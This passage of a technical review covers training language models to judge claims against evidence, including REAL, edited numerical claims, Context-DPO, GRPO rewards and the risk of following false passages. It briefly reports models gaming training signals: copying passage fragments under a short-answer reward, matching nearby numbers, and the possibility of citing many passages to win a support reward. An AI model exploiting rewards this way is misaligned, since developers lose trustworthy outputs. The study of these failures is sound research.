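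REAL also restores the NEI verdict, which standard fine-tuning had left out. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the model needed these particular examples or just some examples labelled NEI. REAL's training data also includes no documents that are missing only irrelevant sentences, so a model could partly learn to abstain whenever a document seems incomplete. Two additions to the training data would address much of this: documents that have lost only irrelevant sentences, with the original verdict as the target, and documents with altered evidence, with the opposite verdict as the target.

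REAL's results are already useful to a developer who wants a fact-checker that withholds its verdict when a search fails. Such a system often receives passages that are about the right subject but don't settle the claim, and REAL trains models for a similar situation.

### Changing the numbers

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) tests models with evidence that contradicts the claim, which REAL does not do. Aarnes and Setty used QLoRA to train Qwen3 models on real claims containing numbers, with fact-checking articles as evidence and only two verdicts, true and false. Then they changed the numbers in true claims to make them false. In one example, US unemployment in February 2020 was 3.5% in the evidence and six percent in the edited claim.

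After standard fine-tuning on unedited claims, Qwen3-8B recognized 95.83% of the true claims but rejected only 8.65% of the edited ones, down from 62.80% before fine-tuning. Losing the option to abstain can't explain this drop, because the model never had that option and the evidence was always in the prompt. In this case, standard fine-tuning made the model much less responsive to the content of the evidence.

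That doesn't mean the model answered from memory. Articles that confirm a claim may read differently from articles that debunk one, even without their verdict summaries. A model could learn to recognize a confirming article from these differences and answer "true" without comparing the numbers that settle the claim.

Training on edited claims as well raised the rejection rate to 97.67%, compared with 73.96% for GPT-5.4 Pro without special training. This comparison overstates the small model's advantage. Some of the edits replaced a number with # symbols, and Aarnes and Setty labelled the resulting claims false, although NEI would fit better. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 17% of these masked claims but between 86% and 93% of the claims with four of the other five kinds of edit.

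They also tested the models on 5,227 pairs from VitaminC in which the claim stays the same and only a number in the evidence changes. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges the claim correctly with both versions of the evidence.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | VitaminC pairs correct | Accuracy on original and edited claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.25% | not given |
| Edited claims | 54.45% | 97.52% |
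| VitaminC | 96.56% | 80.86% |
| Both | 97.15% | 98.20% |

Training on edited claims made the model worse when the evidence was edited instead. It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were close, so it took "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million. That rule had worked in training because the edits moved the number in the claim away from the one in the evidence. Training on both datasets worked slightly better than training on either alone. A model can therefore learn to handle the kind of change it is trained on without learning to read evidence in general, and REAL may have the same problem.

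The improvement from VitaminC training is smaller than it looks in the table. The untrained model gave no readable verdict in 5.92% of cases, and the scoring counted these as errors. When it did give a readable verdict, it was right 96.68% of the time, compared with 98.05% for the model trained on VitaminC. The untrained model also wrote out its reasoning before its verdict, while the trained models gave only a verdict.

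Removing examples with duplicate claims, a routine cleaning step, can destroy this kind of training data. Aarnes and Setty's program normally did this, which would have cut their VitaminC sample from 16,000 examples to 7,987 by discarding one half of every pair. They changed the program to keep examples that share a claim but have different labels.

### Training on preferences

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model the right answer. Preference training also shows it a wrong one to avoid. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built passages about well-known people and places, swapped in a false fact, and wrote two answers to each question. The preferred answer follows the passage and the rejected one follows the truth. Their method uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

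−log σ(β[log π(y_w)/π₀(y_w) − log π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)])

Here π(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y, and π₀(y) is that probability before training, both for the same passage and question. The preferred answer, y_w, is the one in the passage, and the rejected answer, y_l, is the remembered one. The loss falls as the model moves probability from y_l to y_w, and β sets how strongly the loss depends on the difference.

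The table gives the share of single-fact questions that each model answered from the false passage. The prompt column shows results for the more effective of two reworded prompts.

| Model | Untrained | Reworded prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
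| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers had almost no effect in the table. That may be due to the training settings, and not because a model has to see the remembered answer rejected. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on the same benchmark, supervised fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B's score from 49.2 to 65.1, and Context-DPO raised it to 66.3.

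Neither gain carried over to FaithEval, a multiple-choice test of answering from a text, where the untrained model scored 52.0, the supervised version 43.0 and the Context-DPO version 37.5. Training on one style of false passage can apparently make a model worse at using texts in other ways.

### Training on rewards

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, not a written example of each. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to one prompt and scores each answer by

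A = (r − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

where r is the answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two of eight answers follow the passage and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The two get A = 1.73 and the others −0.58. If no answer follows the passage, every A is zero and the model gets no signal from the reward. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that such training can move a model towards the evidence or away from it, depending on what earns the reward, provided that the model tries the rewarded action often enough.

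Si and colleagues' method, CANOE, trains models on 10,000 artificial questions. Some passages state the answer directly, some require several steps to reach it, some are mixed with unrelated passages, and some contradict common knowledge. The model writes a long answer and then a short one. It earns one reward if the short answer matches the target, a second if the format is correct, and a third if it can still find the right short answer when the long answer replaces the passage in a new prompt. In early experiments that rewarded only the short answer, the models started copying fragments of the passage and lost the ability to write full answers.

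They report that Llama 3 8B's overall score on 11 tasks improved by 22.6%. The tasks include summarizing and simplifying text as well as answering questions, so the score doesn't isolate conflicts between text and memory.

Several methods from 2026 change what the model is rewarded for. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses GRPO to train on questions that each come with two different contexts, a design close to VitaminC's. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) gives medical answers a much higher reward when their evidence supports them than when it doesn't, even if the unsupported answer is correct. It also limits how much the model can retrieve, because the model could otherwise cite many passages for each statement on the chance that one supports it. *GRACE* (2026) uses a small language model to label each reasoning step as faithful to the text or not, and adds a reward based on those labels.

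Because a model can answer correctly from memory, it is sensible to reward faithfulness to the evidence separately from correctness. But a language model that grades faithfulness can also rely on its own memory, as GPT-4o did when it marked down the answer about motor oil for toothache. Using a program to check the answer, such as by matching it against the altered fact in a passage, avoids this problem.

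It is also unclear how much new ability any of this training creates. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, and attributes the gains to mechanisms the models already had. In its tests, supervised training on conflicting passages beat a matched control by only 0.044. The conclusion fits Pandere and colleagues' finding that mostly the same attention heads matter before and after tuning.

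### Does the model then follow false text?

A model that learns to follow the text will also follow it when it is false. Context-DPO measures this directly, because every passage in its test contained a falsehood. Training raised the share of answers that Llama 3 8B took from the passage from 35.8% to 69.7%, which helps a developer who wants answers from the document but nearly doubles the rate of false answers. Bi and colleagues found no loss on TruthfulQA, but that test measures whether models repeat common misconceptions, not whether they repeat a false passage.

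The training doesn't seem to put the falsehoods into the model's memory. After Li, Rawat and colleagues trained the largest PaLM model on altered passages, it gave the false answers to 0.7% of the training questions when asked without a passage, compared with 0.6% before. The damage is therefore mostly limited to prompts that contain false text. Nobody has measured this damage for REAL. Learning to abstain when evidence is missing doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to accept false text, but only a test with altered evidence would show whether it does.

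The usual reply to the objection is that judging whether a text supports a claim and judging whether the text is reliable are separate tasks. A model that reads accurately does the first one well, and another part of the system can check the source. A simple calculation shows how far this reply goes. Let s be the probability that a model reads the text correctly and q the probability that the text points to the true verdict. With two verdicts and independent errors, the final verdict is true with probability

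sq + (1 − s)(1 − q)

The second term covers cases in which the model misreads a false text and so reaches the correct verdict by accident. Better reading raises the total only if q is above one half, so its value depends on the search that supplies the text. With s = 0.98 and q = 0.9, the verdict is correct 88% of the time. If a model could judge 80% of the same claims correctly from memory, using the text would improve its accuracy only if q were above about 0.81.

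The reply is convincing for a system that checks its sources, or that tells users which document a verdict is based on. It is much weaker for a system that shows only the word SUPPORTS, because most readers will take that to mean the claim is true.

Aharoni and colleagues trained a version of T5 to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory, so that a program can flag disagreements for checking. With altered passages, the two answers were identical in only 18.46% of cases. But the answers from memory weren't fully independent of the text. They were correct 44.69% of the time with an altered passage and 31.14% with an empty one, perhaps because the model used hints in the altered passage. The flag would also be of little use for recent or obscure claims, about which the model has no stored information.

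Developers can adjust a model's reliance on the text after training. Wang and colleagues' method, which steers a large model with two small ones, lets them increase or reduce it for each prompt, for example according to how reliable the source is. LoRA gives coarser control. It leaves the original weights unchanged, so a system can use the added matrices when judging whether the text supports the claim and turn them off when assessing the source. Turning them off may matter because Aarnes and Setty's trained model gave only a verdict even when prompted to reason step by step.
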